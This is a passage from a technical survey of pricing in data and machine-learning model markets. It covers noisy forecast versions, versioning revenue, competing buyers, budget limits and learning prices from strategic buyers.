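A buyer in the bidding design could use the averaging trick if it were allowed to bid repeatedly. Suppose the logistics company keeps bidding zero with σ at 10, and the operator draws new noise each time. Each bid gets the company a free forecast, with errors of about 10,000 visitors in the counts. Averaging four forecasts halves those errors, and averaging 25 divides them by five.

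The average still responds too weakly to traffic, because every forecast uses the shrunken coefficient. If the company also receives forecasts for past weeks, it can correct this by comparing them with its own demand record and scaling the forecasts up. With four free visits, it then gets the accuracy of a $500 bid, which would have cost about $1,300. With 25 visits, it matches the accuracy of an $800 bid and saves about $3,800.

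Even with masking, a company can get forecasts cheaply by making repeated low bids. Suppose full data would add ten points, the market price is $1,000 and the accuracy curve is a straight line. A bid of $100 reveals a tenth of the 1s in the calendar and costs $50. After ten such bids, the company has seen about 65 per cent of the 1s for $500. A single bid for the same accuracy would cost about $2,100.

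Agarwal and colleagues exclude this by assuming that each buyer comes once and leaves with its predictions. A real operator would have to enforce that. The operator could easily spot the same demand record arriving 25 times in a row, but a buyer could alter the record slightly each time. A buyer can also open several accounts, as Wu and colleagues point out in discussing sellers of noisy versions.

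*Protecting Data Markets from Strategic Buyers* addresses a related strategy, in which buyers keep bidding low to bring the market price down. One of its defences makes low bidders wait before bidding again. This would also hinder averaging, since a company that needs next week's forecast cannot wait 25 times. Zhang and colleagues report that a user study and simulations support the approach, although some of its protections lack theoretical guarantees.

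It seems better for the operator to add the noise in layers and use the same layers for everyone. The data for an $800 bid would be the true counts plus one layer, and the data for a $500 bid would be those same noisy counts plus a second layer. Combining both versions, or many copies of one, would then be no better than using the most accurate copy alone.

The layers have to be independent. If the operator stored a single set of random numbers and multiplied it by each buyer's shortfall, a buyer with two different versions could work out the noise and remove it completely.

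Chen and colleagues' seller could also use layered noise. Their second condition is necessary because each sale comes with fresh noise. With shared layers, it would be enough for better versions to cost more. The drawback is that all buyers of a version would get the same draw of noise. If that draw happened to do little harm, every low bidder would benefit until the operator replaced it.

Buyers can also copy a model by studying its output. Cong and colleagues describe customers of online prediction services who buy some predictions, train their own model to imitate them and then make the remaining predictions at almost no cost. These customers supply the inputs, so they can use them to train the copy. Copying is hard under the bidding design because the logistics company never sees the foot-traffic counts behind its forecasts.

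### Neural networks

Chen and colleagues left neural networks, images and text to future work. They note that when theory does not show how error changes with noise, a broker can always measure it. For a neural network, the broker could add noise to the parameters, test many copies at each noise level and sell only versions whose measured error rises with the noise.

In Wu and colleagues' example, the seller adds noise to the prediction instead of the parameters, which suggests a simpler method. If the noise is independent and averages zero, it raises the expected squared error by exactly its variance, whatever the model. An operator in the bidding design could add noise to a finished forecast in the same way. The operator would need only one training run, and a higher bid could never bring a worse forecast on average. Buyers could still average out the noise over repeated forecasts unless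 the operator reused it.

Cong and colleagues describe a marketplace by Liu and co-authors in which noise also protects privacy. The broker trains several versions of a model on different subsets of the data, and adds noise to the training objective to limit what each version can reveal about any one record. A less noisy version predicts better but exposes the data owners more, so they receive more compensation. The marketplace cannot adjust prices when demand changes.

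### Pricing data and models together

Liu and co-authors' broker sets model prices and then pays the data owners. Ren, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *TripleWin*, argue that fixing one set of prices before the other favours one side of the market, and calculate both together. Their market has data sellers, model producers and model buyers, and two formulas connect the prices:

model price = producer's fixed cost + (1 + margin) × total paid for data

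payment to a dataset = its fixed cost + its share × ρ × model price / (1 + margin)

A dataset's share reflects its average contribution to the model's performance. The number ρ is below 1 and determines how much of the model price flows back to the data sellers. (The second formula is a simplified form for the case in which all buyers of a model pay the same price, as they do once prices settle.)

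Suppose a producer has a fixed cost of $3 and a margin of 10 per cent, and uses four datasets with fixed costs of $0.25 each, and let ρ be 0.6. If the calculation starts with a model price of $3, the data sellers receive $2.64 in total, which raises the model price to $5.90. The higher price raises the data payments, which raise the model price to $7.64. Each increase in the model price is 60 per cent of the one before, so the price settles at $10.25, of which the data sellers receive $6.59. Ren and colleagues prove that such a market has exactly one set of stable prices and that the calculation reaches it from any starting point.

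In tests on 30 randomly generated markets, the method satisfied both the model buyer and the data sellers in an average of 98 per cent of possible trades, compared with 89 per cent for the best alternative. The markets' contribution shares came from models trained on eight standard datasets. These models included ResNet, a neural network for images, and a simpler kind of neural network.

However, the simulated buyers were easy to satisfy, since each was willing to pay between $25 and $100 and the average price was $14.46. The stable price depends only on costs, the margin and ρ, so a buyer who values the model at $100 pays the same as one who values it at $25. Ren and colleagues show how to price neural networks and training data together, but they sell each model in a single version, without the noisy versions that let buyers with different values pay different amounts.

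## Whether selling degraded versions raises revenue

A market for accuracy can be truthful without selling degraded versions. Under a posted price, buyers who bid at least that price get full accuracy and the rest get nothing. Honest bidding is a best choice there too, and the operator doesn't have to train extra models for low bids. Noisy forecasts for low bidders therefore need a justification other than truthfulness, and the obvious one is higher revenue.

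Selling degraded versions does not raise revenue from the buyers in the 2019 design. If buyers differ only in what a point of accuracy is worth to them, no way of degrading the data earns more than the best posted price. Degraded versions can raise revenue when noise hurts some buyers much more than others, or when buyers have limited budgets.

### One threshold is enough when value is proportional to accuracy

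Take a group of buyers with the same prediction task but different values of accuracy. They all face the same accuracy curve, h(z), and under Myerson's formula each small piece of accuracy costs the lowest bid that would have secured it. A piece that becomes available at a bid of z therefore brings in z from every buyer whose value is at least z, and nothing from the rest. Adding up the pieces gives

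average revenue per buyer = ∫ z · Pr(μ ≥ z) dh(z)

where Pr(μ ≥ z) is the share of buyers whose value is at least z.

The product z · Pr(μ ≥ z) is also what a posted price of z would earn per point of accuracy. An operator that degrades data is in effect selling different points at different posted prices, and its revenue is a weighted average of what those prices earn. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so

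average revenue per buyer ≤ full gain × largest value of z · Pr(μ ≥ z)

The operator reaches this limit by charging, for every point, the price z that earns the most revenue. An entry fee doesn't raise the limit. At most, the fee recovers the discount of the lowest-value buyer who still takes part, and the operator could collect the same amount by charging that buyer its full value for each point.

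This example uses an invented market to show how much money is at stake, with figures newly calculated from the payment formula rather than taken from the literature. Half the buyers value each point of improvement in their forecasts at $600 and half at $1,500, and undegraded data improve everyone's forecasts by 10 points. Under linear degradation, accuracy rises linearly with the bid until the bid reaches the market price.

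| Rule | $600 buyer pays | $1,500 buyer pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted price of $600 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Posted price of $1,500 | $0 | $15,000 | $7,500 |
| Linear degradation, market price $1,000 | $1,800 | $5,000 | $3,400 |
| Linear degradation, market price $1,500 | $1,200 | $7,500 | $4,350 |

With linear degradation, the operator earns no more than $4,350 at any other market price. At a market price of $1,500, it collects $1,200 from each low-value buyer, who gets four points. But it loses $7,500 on each high-value buyer, because the points available at low bids are now cheap for everyone.

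Even the posted price of $600 raises more revenue than the best linear degradation, and it gives every buyer full accuracy. Only the low-value buyers have a reason to prefer degradation, since they gain $1,200 from it and nothing under either posted price.

Linear degradation can always earn at least half as much as the best posted price. If the operator uses that price as its market price, everyone who would have paid it pays half as much, and the others pay something. Linear degradation earns exactly half when all buyers have the same value. If values are spread evenly between zero and $2,000 a point, it can earn three-quarters, or $3,750 compared with $5,000. Heavier noise reduces the loss because it makes the accuracy curve more like that of a posted price.

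Agarwal and colleagues set a modest revenue goal: to come close to what the best fixed price would have earned under the same degradation rule. In the invented market, an operator could meet that goal perfectly and earn $4,350 per buyer, when a posted price without degradation would have earned $7,500. However, degradation makes revenue change smoothly with the market price, which helps an operator that has to learn the price from successive buyers.

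### Two tasks that need different data

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a single take-it-or-leave-it price earns the seller the most when each buyer has one private number, but they argue that this result does not apply to their market because each buyer also has a prediction task. Their counterexample has two kinds of buyer, each with a different task, and two datasets. Each dataset predicts a different one of the tasks perfectly and is useless for the other. The seller should charge each kind of buyer its own value for the dataset it needs, so one posted price for everything is not optimal.

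If half the buyers value each point of accuracy at $600, the other half value it at $1,500, and the full gain is 10 points, a seller who can charge the two groups separate prices earns an average of $10,500 per buyer. With the best common price, the seller earns $7,500 per buyer.

The example is a good argument for letting the price depend on the task, but it doesn't show that adding noise raises revenue. If the operator keeps a common market price and noise affects both tasks in the same way, the earlier calculation still applies, so degradation brings in at most $7,500, and linear degradation at most $4,350.

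Adding noise could, by luck, have the same effect as charging separate prices. At a market price of $1,500, the first task's forecasts might stay accurate for any bid of $600 or more, while the second task's became useless for any bid below $1,500. The operator would then collect the full $10,500. But if the tasks' sensitivity to noise were reversed, the operator would earn only $3,000 at the same market price. An operator that knows which task is worth more would do better to set two prices.

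Each buyer already hands over its task, so the operator could fix a price for each kind of task in advance. Bids would remain truthful because the price would still not depend on them. Once the task is known, only one private number remains, so the single-threshold argument applies to each task separately.

Learning so many prices is difficult in practice. If few buyers bring the same task, the operator has little evidence of what each task is worth to them. It could group similar tasks, such as all forecasts of retail demand, and set one price per group. Narrower groups would bring prices closer to buyers' values but leave fewer past bids from which to estimate each price.

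Agarwal and colleagues add that if datasets help different buyers to different degrees, even a take-it-or-leave-it price for each dataset might not be best. The point is stronger when the operator cannot see what a buyer needs. *Towards data auctions with externalities*, also by Agarwal and colleagues, summarises what economists know about selling several goods to a buyer with a private value for each. The seller sometimes earns most by bundling goods, or by selling lottery tickets that give the buyer only a chance of receiving them. A 60 per cent chance of a perfect forecast is much like a degraded forecast, so intermediate quality can raise revenue in such a market, although Myerson's formula no longer works there.

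### Buyers who differ in how much noise hurts them

Selling several qualities of a product at different prices is called versioning. In *Information Goods and Vertical Differentiation*, Bhargava and Choudhary (2001) studied a seller whose customers will each pay an amount proportional to quality, as buyers in the accuracy market do. They found that versioning is not the best strategy when the highest quality offers the most benefit for its cost, and that many information goods meet this condition. Forecasts seem to meet it too, since an operator that has trained a model on clean data saves nothing by delivering a noisy forecast.

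The two researchers reached a result more favourable to versioning in *When Is Versioning Optimal for Information Goods?* (2008), which concerns goods that cost the same to supply at any quality. Versioning raises profit when the lower-quality version would reach a larger share of the market than the higher-quality one, if each were sold alone at its most profitable price. A seller can create this condition if it can lower quality in a way that reduces the good's value by a larger fraction for customers who value it highly than for those who value it less.

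Here is an example with equal numbers of two kinds of buyer:

| | Full forecast | Degraded forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to high-value buyers | $15,000 | $6,000 |
| Worth to low-value buyers | $6,000 | $5,000 |

If the operator sells only the full forecast, its best price is $15,000. Half the buyers pay it, so revenue averages $7,500 across all buyers. If it sells only the degraded forecast, its best price is $5,000, and everyone buys. The degraded forecast reaches more buyers, so the operator should offer both.

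The seller can charge $5,000 for the degraded forecast. A high-value buyer would gain $1,000 by choosing it, so the full forecast can cost at most $14,000. Average revenue is then $9,500, which is $2,000 more than from selling the full forecast alone.

The result depends on what the degraded forecast is worth to low-value buyers. Noise removes 60 per cent of the forecast's value for high-value buyers. If it did the same for low-value buyers, the degraded forecast would be worth $2,400 to them. The operator would then have to cut the price of the full forecast to $11,400 to keep its high-value buyers, and would earn $6,900 on average, less than with no degraded version. Selling both versions raises revenue only if low-value buyers value the degraded one at more than $3,000. Above that same value, the degraded forecast sold alone would also earn more at a price all buyers would pay than at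 $6,000, which only half would pay.

*Second-degree Price Discrimination* (2025) states the same test in terms of units sold. A seller should offer both versions, with the inferior one cheaper, exactly when the inferior version would sell more units than the better one if each were sold alone. In principle, an operator could apply the test by selling one version at a time, without working out how every buyer values both.

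Bhargava and Choudhary conclude that a seller with one version should consider adding a lower-quality one if the cost of serving a customer falls, but need not if it rises. In the example, versioning pays as long as serving each buyer costs less than $4,000. Falling computing costs would therefore make degraded forecasts more attractive to sell, unless calculating the bills required too many extra training runs.

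Some data buyers probably fit this pattern. The parcel warehouse that needs 99 per cent accuracy might pay a great deal for full quality and little for anything less, while a small shop that wants a rough idea of next week's trade might hardly notice the noise. But the high-value buyers could instead be the ones who can manage with a rough forecast, in which case a cheap degraded version would tempt them away from the expensive one.

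Buyers cannot express these preferences through a single bid per point of accuracy, so the operator would do better with a short price list of $14,000 for the full forecast and $5,000 for the degraded one. Selling a degraded version helps only because the operator cannot tell the buyers apart. If it could recognise the warehouse and the shop from their tasks, it could charge them $15,000 and $6,000 for full forecasts and earn an average of $10,500 without adding noise.

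### Rivals who pay to keep data from each other

The 2019 design ignores competition between buyers. In their 2024 paper, Agarwal, Dahleh and two other colleagues add it by subtracting a loss for every rival that gets the data:

value to a firm = value of its own accuracy − losses from rivals' accuracy

Each firm's loss is proportional to its rival's gain in accuracy. This formula is exact in one model of two firms that sell at fixed prices and compete on quality, and approximately right for small improvements when firms compete by choosing how much to produce.

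If one retailer values a forecast at $10,000 and its rival values it at $3,000, a seller who knows these values can sell to both and earn $13,000. But if the first retailer would lose $4,000 from its rival having the forecast, it would pay up to $14,000 to be the only buyer, $10,000 for the forecast and $4,000 to keep it from the rival. The seller could then earn $1,000 more by selling only to the first retailer.

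Under the most profitable policy, the seller threatens to supply the data to all the rivals of any firm that refuses to take part. Firms may then pay even when they receive no data, because paying reduces the chance that a rival gets it.

When values are private, the seller sets a threshold for each firm. Suppose a full forecast is equally likely to be worth any amount between zero and $20,000 to a firm. Without rivals, the best posted price is $10,000, which half of firms would pay, so the seller earns $5,000 per firm on average. Now suppose there are two such firms, and each expects to lose $4,000 if the other has the forecast. If firms have private knowledge of the harm they cause but not of the harm they suffer, the rule in the 2024 paper raises each threshold to $12,000.

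A firm whose value is above the threshold gets the forecast and pays $12,000. Every firm also pays $2,400, whether or not it gets the forecast, because there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival will not get it. The seller now earns $7,200 per firm instead of $5,000, although each firm's chance of getting the forecast falls from 50 to 40 per cent. A seller who wanted to maximise the firms' combined benefit would instead serve any firm that valued the forecast at $4,000 or more.

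This rule gives each firm either all the data or none. The model allows every level of accuracy in between, but the seller gains nothing by offering them. When two of the noisy market's designers looked for the most profitable rule, they arrived at thresholds without noise. The seller also doesn't need to know how a firm's model turns data into accuracy, only that more data never reduce it.

The result is less general when only the firm itself knows how much each rival would hurt it. The researchers prove that finding the most profitable rule is then at least as hard as finding the best way to sell several goods to one buyer, which may require lotteries. They still get the all-or-nothing rule if they consider only a simpler class of rules or assume that each firm's losses are a known multiple of its own value. An earlier version of the paper claimed a general solution, and the researchers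 credit Haifeng Xu and an anonymous referee with showing that the claim was wrong.

All-or-nothing sales can also fail if the harm depends on more than accuracy, such as how similar two firms' predictions are. And some buyers, such as banks that share information about fraud, benefit when others have the data.

*Selling Information in Competitive Environments* (Bonatti, Dahleh and colleagues, 2023) studies a seller of advice who does use something like noise. Each buyer chooses between two actions, only one of which is right, and loses money when its competitors choose correctly. The seller would like to give low-value buyers the wrong advice to make the right advice more exclusive. But a buyer who knew that the advice was usually wrong would do the opposite, so if both actions are equally likely to be right, the worst advice the seller can give is correct half the time.

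The seller can still choose when to be correct, and it earns the most by advising every buyer correctly when all of them have low values and giving a buyer wrong advice only when a competitor values the information much more. This degradation is profitable, but it depends on what rivals are willing to pay, unlike the random noise in the 2019 design. Bonatti and colleagues find that the need to keep advice credible limits exclusivity more as competition increases.

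Exclusive sales would be hard to add to a market where buyers arrive one at a time. The operator would have to collect rivals' bids at the same time, or promise an early buyer to turn later ones away. It would also have to convince firms that it would carry out its threat, since a firm that doubted this would have little reason to pay without receiving anything.

Platforms such as Snowflake Marketplace and AWS Data Exchange mostly let sellers post fixed prices and buyers choose freely. *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality* (Hossain and Chen, 2023) shows that this can leave competing buyers much worse off than if they had chosen differently. In a version of the paper's example, each of five firms can buy its favourite dataset for a net gain of $10,000 or a different one for $9,900, but each firm that buys its favourite costs each of the other four $2,500. Every firm still buys its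 favourite because it does not bear the harm it causes. All five end up with nothing, whereas each would have gained $9,900 if they had all bought the other dataset.

Hossain and Chen propose that the platform charge buyers for the harm they are likely to cause and compensate them for the harm they are likely to suffer. If the platform predicts the harm accurately and charges for all of it, buyers make the choices that are best for them as a group. The charges and compensation cancel out, so the platform earns nothing from them, though it could add a fixed fee.

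### Buyers with limited budgets

The single-threshold argument assumes that buyers can afford what accuracy is worth to them. *Non-Linear Pricing Restores Tractability for a Data Seller* (Ray Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, buyers can purchase any fraction of a dataset, and the precision of their estimates rises in proportion to the amount they buy. Part of a dataset is therefore a lower-quality version of the whole.

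In a variation on one of their examples, nine small firms each value a dataset at $100 and have $99 to spend. One large firm values it at $89,100 but has only $990 to spend. If the seller charges $100 for the whole dataset and proportionally less for a part, each small firm buys 99 per cent of it, the large firm buys all of it, and the seller earns $991. If the seller charges $990, only the large firm buys, and the seller earns $990.

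The seller can almost double its revenue by charging $99 for the first 99 per cent of the records and $891 for the last 1 per cent. The small firms buy only the first 99 per cent, the large firm buys everything, and all ten spend their whole budgets, for a total of $1,881. Without the budget limit, the seller would ignore the small firms and charge the large one $89,100. Since the large firm cannot pay that much, the seller loses little by serving the small firms too.

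Ray Chaudhury and colleagues prove that the best price schedule for each dataset has this form, with straight segments that become steeper as the buyer takes more. A computer can find the best schedules quickly, even with many datasets and buyers. But if the seller must charge the same rate for every record in a dataset, *Revenue-Optimal Pricing for Budget-Constrained Buyers in Data Markets* shows that no fast method can come arbitrarily close to the best revenue in every case unless P = NP. Fast methods can guarantee about 63 per cent of the best revenue, or half if the seller must price datasets as they arrive.

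The advantage of steeper schedules may be small in practice. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues tested them on Californian housing data, which they divided into four datasets covering income, buildings, population and location. Each simulated buyer wanted to predict house prices in a different area. In markets of up to 20 buyers, the best schedules earned at most 1.1 times as much as the best flat rates. The researchers conjecture that the best schedules can never earn more than twice as much.

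If the price schedule gets steeper, buyers have a reason to open several accounts and buy only the cheap part through each. The researchers reply that this would not work because the accounts would receive overlapping records. That is true if the seller gives every account the same records in the same order. An operator can prevent averaging in a similar way, by reusing the same layers of noise. But if each account received a fresh random selection, two accounts in the example could together obtain nearly the whole dataset for $198 instead of $990.

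### Sellers who undercut each other

All these calculations assume one seller, or an operator that sets prices for everyone. In *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets*, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues show why competing sellers may never settle on stable prices. Their example has two sellers, many small buyers and one large buyer. Buyers spend their budgets on whatever gives them the most information for their money.

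The price war might involve ten small buyers and one large one. Each small buyer has a budget of $1 and finds the first dataset ten times as informative as the second. The large buyer has $10 and wants only the first dataset. If the first seller charges $10 and the second charges just under $1, the small buyers choose the second dataset. The first seller can win them back by cutting its price slightly, which raises its revenue from about $10 to about $20. The second seller then cuts its own price, and so on.

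Once the first dataset costs less than about $5, its seller earns more by charging $10 again. The large buyer pays the full $10. The small buyers switch to the second dataset, which by then costs about $0.50, or half their money, and spend the other half on a small part of the first. The second seller can then raise its price to nearly $1, and the price war starts over. In a larger version of the example, whatever the prices, at least one seller can increase its revenue by more than 36 per cent by changing its own price.

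Price schedules that get steeper make prices in such markets somewhat more stable. They do not guarantee stability, but the researchers prove that there is always a set of schedules under which no seller could more than double its revenue by switching to a flat rate. In their simulations, where news agencies sold data to firms that wanted to predict share prices and kept adjusting their prices in response to one another, prices stabilized every time.

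## Learning the price from successive buyers

The operator of a new market does not know what accuracy is worth to its buyers, so it has to find a good price by trial, one buyer at a time. Agarwal and colleagues use multiplicative weights, a standard learning method that keeps a list of candidate prices and favours those that would have earned the most so far.

The operator still has to choose each price before it sees the bid. If it always set the price equal to the bid, which earns the most under linear degradation, a buyer could bid 0.10 instead of 5, get the same accuracy and pay 0.05 per unit instead of 2.50.

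Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) point out in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* that buyers have no reason to misreport as long as each round brings a new buyer and the price depends only on previous buyers' bids.

### One price for all the data

With four candidate prices for each of 50 datasets, there are more than a million trillion trillion possible price lists. Multiplicative weights would need a separate weight for each one. The designers therefore use a single price for all the data, and cite a proof that learning in such settings is intractable.

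That proof is less direct than they suggest. *Learning in Auctions* (Daskalakis and Syrgkanis, 2015) studies bidders, not sellers. It shows that, unless hard problems have fast randomised solutions, which few computer scientists expect, a bidder in many simultaneous second-price auctions has no fast way to learn to bid with vanishing regret, even if every bidder wants only one item.

In *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing*, Huh and Kandasamy (2025) prove a similar result for sellers. The seller sets each price as a weighted sum of facts about the buyer or the good. Under a similar assumption about hard problems, no fast method can reliably approach the best such formula, even when all bids are honest. A seller can get within a chosen margin of it, but computing time rises steeply as the margin shrinks.

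*Learning to Price Homogeneous Data* (Chen, Huh and Kandasamy, 2024) studies a seller who has many interchangeable records and sets a price for each quantity. This problem lies between learning a single price and learning a price for every dataset. The seller knows what every type of buyer would pay for each quantity, but not how common the types are, and learns a buyer's type only if the buyer purchases something. By setting a high price, the seller may therefore lose both a sale and the chance to learn the buyer's type.

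The researchers show that with m types of buyer, a price schedule never needs more than m steps. This makes learning feasible when there are only a few types, but the computing time per buyer still grows with the number of buyers. With three types and diminishing returns to data, their bound on that time rises about 23-fold when the number of buyers doubles.

The operator can learn separate prices for a few kinds of task much more easily, because it can keep a separate list of weights for each kind. But if it divides its buyers equally among nine kinds, the guaranteed limit on the average loss per buyer triples.

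### One update, step by step

The operator starts by giving every candidate price a weight of 1. When a buyer arrives, the operator draws a price at random, with chances in proportion to the weights. It then trains the model and bills the buyer at that price. Afterwards it calculates what every candidate would have earned from the same bid and task, and updates each weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 + δ × revenue at that price / highest possible bid)

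The number δ controls how fast the operator learns.

Suppose the candidate prices are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the buyer bids 5, and undegraded data would bring a gain of 1. Accuracy is proportional to min(b/p, 1), where b is the bid and p is the price. Under Myerson's formula, the buyer pays p/2 if its bid meets the price and b²/(2p) if it does not. The table uses δ = 0.1 and a highest possible bid of 8.

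| Price | Revenue from a bid of 5 | New weight | Chance in next draw | Chance after 140 such bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.0125 | 24.8% | 6% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.0250 | 25.1% | 36% |
| 6 | 2.08 | 1.0260 | 25.1% | 41% |
| 8 | 1.56 | 1.0195 | 25.0% | 17% |

One buyer barely changes the operator's chance of drawing each price. After 140 identical buyers, the operator mostly draws a price of 4 or 6. It cannot yet tell with much confidence which is better, but choosing the worse one loses only 4 per cent of revenue. A buyer whose forecast improved by 0.1 instead of 1 would move the weights about a tenth as far, because the operator adjusts them according to the revenue each price would have earned.

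### Why the average loss shrinks

Agarwal and colleagues prove that after N buyers, the expected average regret is at most of order

highest possible bid × √(log N / N)

This holds for any sequence of bids and tasks. The proof compares the sum of the weights with the weight of the best single price. Here K is the number of candidate prices, and revenue is expressed as a fraction of the highest possible bid.

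The operator draws prices in proportion to their weights, so each buyer multiplies the total weight by 1 + δ × the operator's expected revenue. The total starts at K, which gives

final total weight ≤ K × exp(δ × operator's total revenue)

The best candidate's weight grows with its own revenue:

final weight of best price ≥ exp(δ × best price's total revenue − δ²N)

One weight cannot exceed the total. Taking logarithms and dividing by δ gives

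best price's total revenue − operator's total revenue ≤ (log K)/δ + δN

A small δ makes the first term large because the operator learns slowly, and a large δ makes the second term large because the operator overreacts. Setting δ to √(log K / N) balances the two terms and limits the average loss to 2√(log K / N).

For 140 buyers and four prices, that δ is about 0.1, as in the table. The bound allows an average loss of 1.59 per buyer, most of the 2.08 that the best candidate earns, but the actual loss in the example is about 0.29. With 100 times as many buyers and a smaller δ, the bound falls to 0.16.

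The best price may also lie between two candidates. The designers assume that changing the price changes revenue by at most a fixed multiple, L, of the price change. They then space the candidates so that every possible price is within 1/(L√N) of one, so considering only the candidates adds at most 1/√N to the average loss. The number of candidates grows with √N, but only its logarithm appears in the bound.

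### Close to the best single price

The guarantee compares the operator's revenue with the revenue from one fixed price applied to every task. Suppose a market has ten equally common kinds of task, and buyers value a point of accuracy at $1,000 for one kind, $500 for the next, then $333, $250 and so on down to $100. If the operator sold one point to one buyer of each kind and charged each buyer's full value, it would earn $2,929. Any posted price equal to one of the values earns $1,000, and no other posted price earns more. With linear degradation, the best market price is $500 and earns about $800.

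An operator with almost no regret could therefore collect little more than a quarter of what task-specific prices would earn. In such a market, sorting tasks into a few kinds would matter far more than learning one price to the nearest dollar.

The bound also rises with the highest possible bid. If the operator allows bids of up to $10,000 a point but the best price is $800, the guarantee is much weaker than necessary. *Multi-scale Online Learning and its Applications to Online Auctions* (Bubeck, Devanur and colleagues, 2017) solves this problem for posted prices. A price of $800 cannot earn more than $800 from a sale, so the method measures each candidate price's revenue on a scale set by that price. The regret is then proportional to the best price, and a high limit on bids adds only a logarithmic factor. The same idea should work with degraded forecasts, because under Myerson's formula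 no unit of accuracy costs more than the market price.

### Posted prices can be learned too

The proof relies on revenue changing smoothly with price, which degradation ensures. If the price rises from 5 to 5.01, revenue from a bid of 5 falls from 2.500 to 2.495 under linear degradation. Under a posted price, it falls from 5 to 0, so no value of L works.

Yet the assumption is stronger than the operator needs. Under Myerson's formula, a buyer pays, for each piece of accuracy, the lowest bid that would have secured it. Lowering the market price by a dollar never reduces the accuracy the buyer gets, and it lowers each of these bids by at most a dollar. This is true of a posted price and of both degradation rules in the 2019 design. The candidate just below the best price therefore always earns nearly as much as the best price, and the rest of the proof still holds. Since a posted price can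 also earn more, ease of learning is a weak argument for degrading forecasts.

The operator's information matters more. From a sealed bid of 5, the operator can work out what every candidate price would have earned. A shop that posts a price sees only whether the customer buys, so it doesn't directly learn how much the customer would have paid. Bubeck and colleagues cite a 2003 result by Kleinberg and Leighton that the average regret in this case falls only in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of buyers. After a million buyers, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 1 per cent of the highest value, compared with 0.1 per cent for a seller who sees bids.

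A seller can also collect bids at the start and post a price afterwards. In *Learn then Decide*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose this for a firm that releases a series of datasets. Early buyers take part in a coin-toss auction like that of Goldberg and colleagues, except that the seller uses each group's bids to estimate the distribution of values, then uses that estimate to set the other group's price. Later buyers pay the higher of the two prices, so nobody gains by waiting.

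Over T datasets, the seller uses the first √T to learn about the market, then combines what it learned with each new dataset's bids. The average regret falls at about the same rate as in the 2019 design, ignoring logarithmic factors. Gao and colleagues assume that each dataset's buyers draw their values independently from one smooth distribution, and that the distributions for different datasets are related. Agarwal and colleagues make neither assumption. In simulations and on bids from a US auction of radio spectrum, the method had lower regret than the alternatives, though spectrum licences, unlike data, are scarce.

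### The cost of testing every candidate

The designers require that the work for each buyer not grow with the number of buyers. They say the price update meets this requirement because it trains and scores a model once per candidate price, but the number of candidates grows with the square root of the number of buyers. For bids between 0 and 8 and linear degradation, the proof requires about 20 candidates for 100 buyers, 200 for 10,000 buyers and 2,000 for a million. Each candidate's revenue also depends on the accuracy at lower bids, so one training run per candidate is not enough.

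The operator can avoid most of this work by reusing models. Under the masking rule, quality depends only on the ratio of bid to price, so a bid of 3 at a price of 6 buys the same quality as a bid of 4 at a price of 8. If the operator sells 20 levels of quality, it can train one model for each level and use the 20 models' scores to calculate the revenue at every candidate price. Adding candidate prices then requires more arithmetic but no more training. The same shortcut works under the noise rule because quality there depends only on the difference between price and bid.

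The operator could also stop refining the grid. With linear degradation, 200 evenly spaced candidate prices between 0 and 8 would cost the operator at most 0.01 per buyer, however many buyers come. The regret would no longer shrink to zero, but it would hardly matter compared with the loss from charging one price for every task.

### Buyers who come back

Suppose a logistics company that buys a forecast every week knows that today's price is 2 and values a unit of accuracy at 5. If it bids 2 instead of 5, it gets the same forecast and pays the same amount. But the operator now calculates that the four candidate prices would have earned 1.00, 0.50, 0.33 and 0.25, so the lowest price gains the most weight, which makes a low price next week more likely.

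*Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2018) describes a seller who always charges the price that would have earned the most from past bids. Returning buyers then have reason to bid no more than the current price, and less when the price is above their value, so the seller's price may end up close to zero.

A regret guarantee does not prevent this, because the operator calculates the best price in hindsight from the bids it received. Amin and colleagues consider a buyer who rejects every price above a few cents. A seller with low regret soon learns to charge a few cents, which is the best price for a buyer who behaves that way. They propose measuring *strategic regret* instead, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer.

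By this measure, no pricing method works against a single buyer who returns every round and cares about the future as much as the present. The seller's loss is at least proportional to the buyer's horizon, the sum of the weights the buyer puts on present and future rounds. For a buyer with a fixed value, *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Mohri and Muñoz, 2014) gives a method that keeps the seller's loss within a logarithmic factor of the lowest possible.

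Amin and colleagues think that many advertisers are impatient, because an advertisement for a film is almost worthless long after the film's release. The logistics company is more patient, because it still values a lower price next year even though last week's forecast is worthless to it. If it discounts future savings by 10 per cent a year, its horizon is about 550 weeks.

*The Limits of Optimal Pricing in the Dark* (Dawkins, Han and Xu, 2021) studies a buyer who consistently acts as if its values were different from its real ones. The seller cannot distinguish this buyer from one who really has those values. The seller's earnings depend on its production costs. If producing more costs nothing, as with copies of data, the seller earns essentially nothing, because the buyer only has to act as if the data were worth almost nothing to it.

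This result is about a seller who sets prices for one buyer. In a large market, one company's bids have little effect on a price that the operator learns from everyone. Huang and colleagues prove that a seller can learn a good posted price if buyers are impatient or if each takes part in only a small share of the rounds. Their seller occasionally charges a random price, so a buyer who bids far from their real value risks missing a good purchase or making a bad one. The seller also adds noise when learning the price, which limits the influence of any one bid.

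Multiplicative weights alone do not limit that influence enough, even though one bid barely moves the weights. Huang and colleagues explain that a small change in price can change how other strategic buyers bid, and their bids then change later prices.

Protection makes learning much slower. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing the average loss to 1 per cent of the highest value takes 10,000 buyers if none return, but 100 million under Huang and colleagues' guarantee.

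Huh and Kandasamy use a simpler defence. Their seller keeps each price secret until the buyer has bid, learns only from a secret random selection of rounds, and sometimes posts a random price. A buyer who underbids risks losing a purchase in a round that has no effect on future prices. They prove that bids stay close to honest in every stable pattern of behaviour among the buyers if every buyer discounts the future to some degree.

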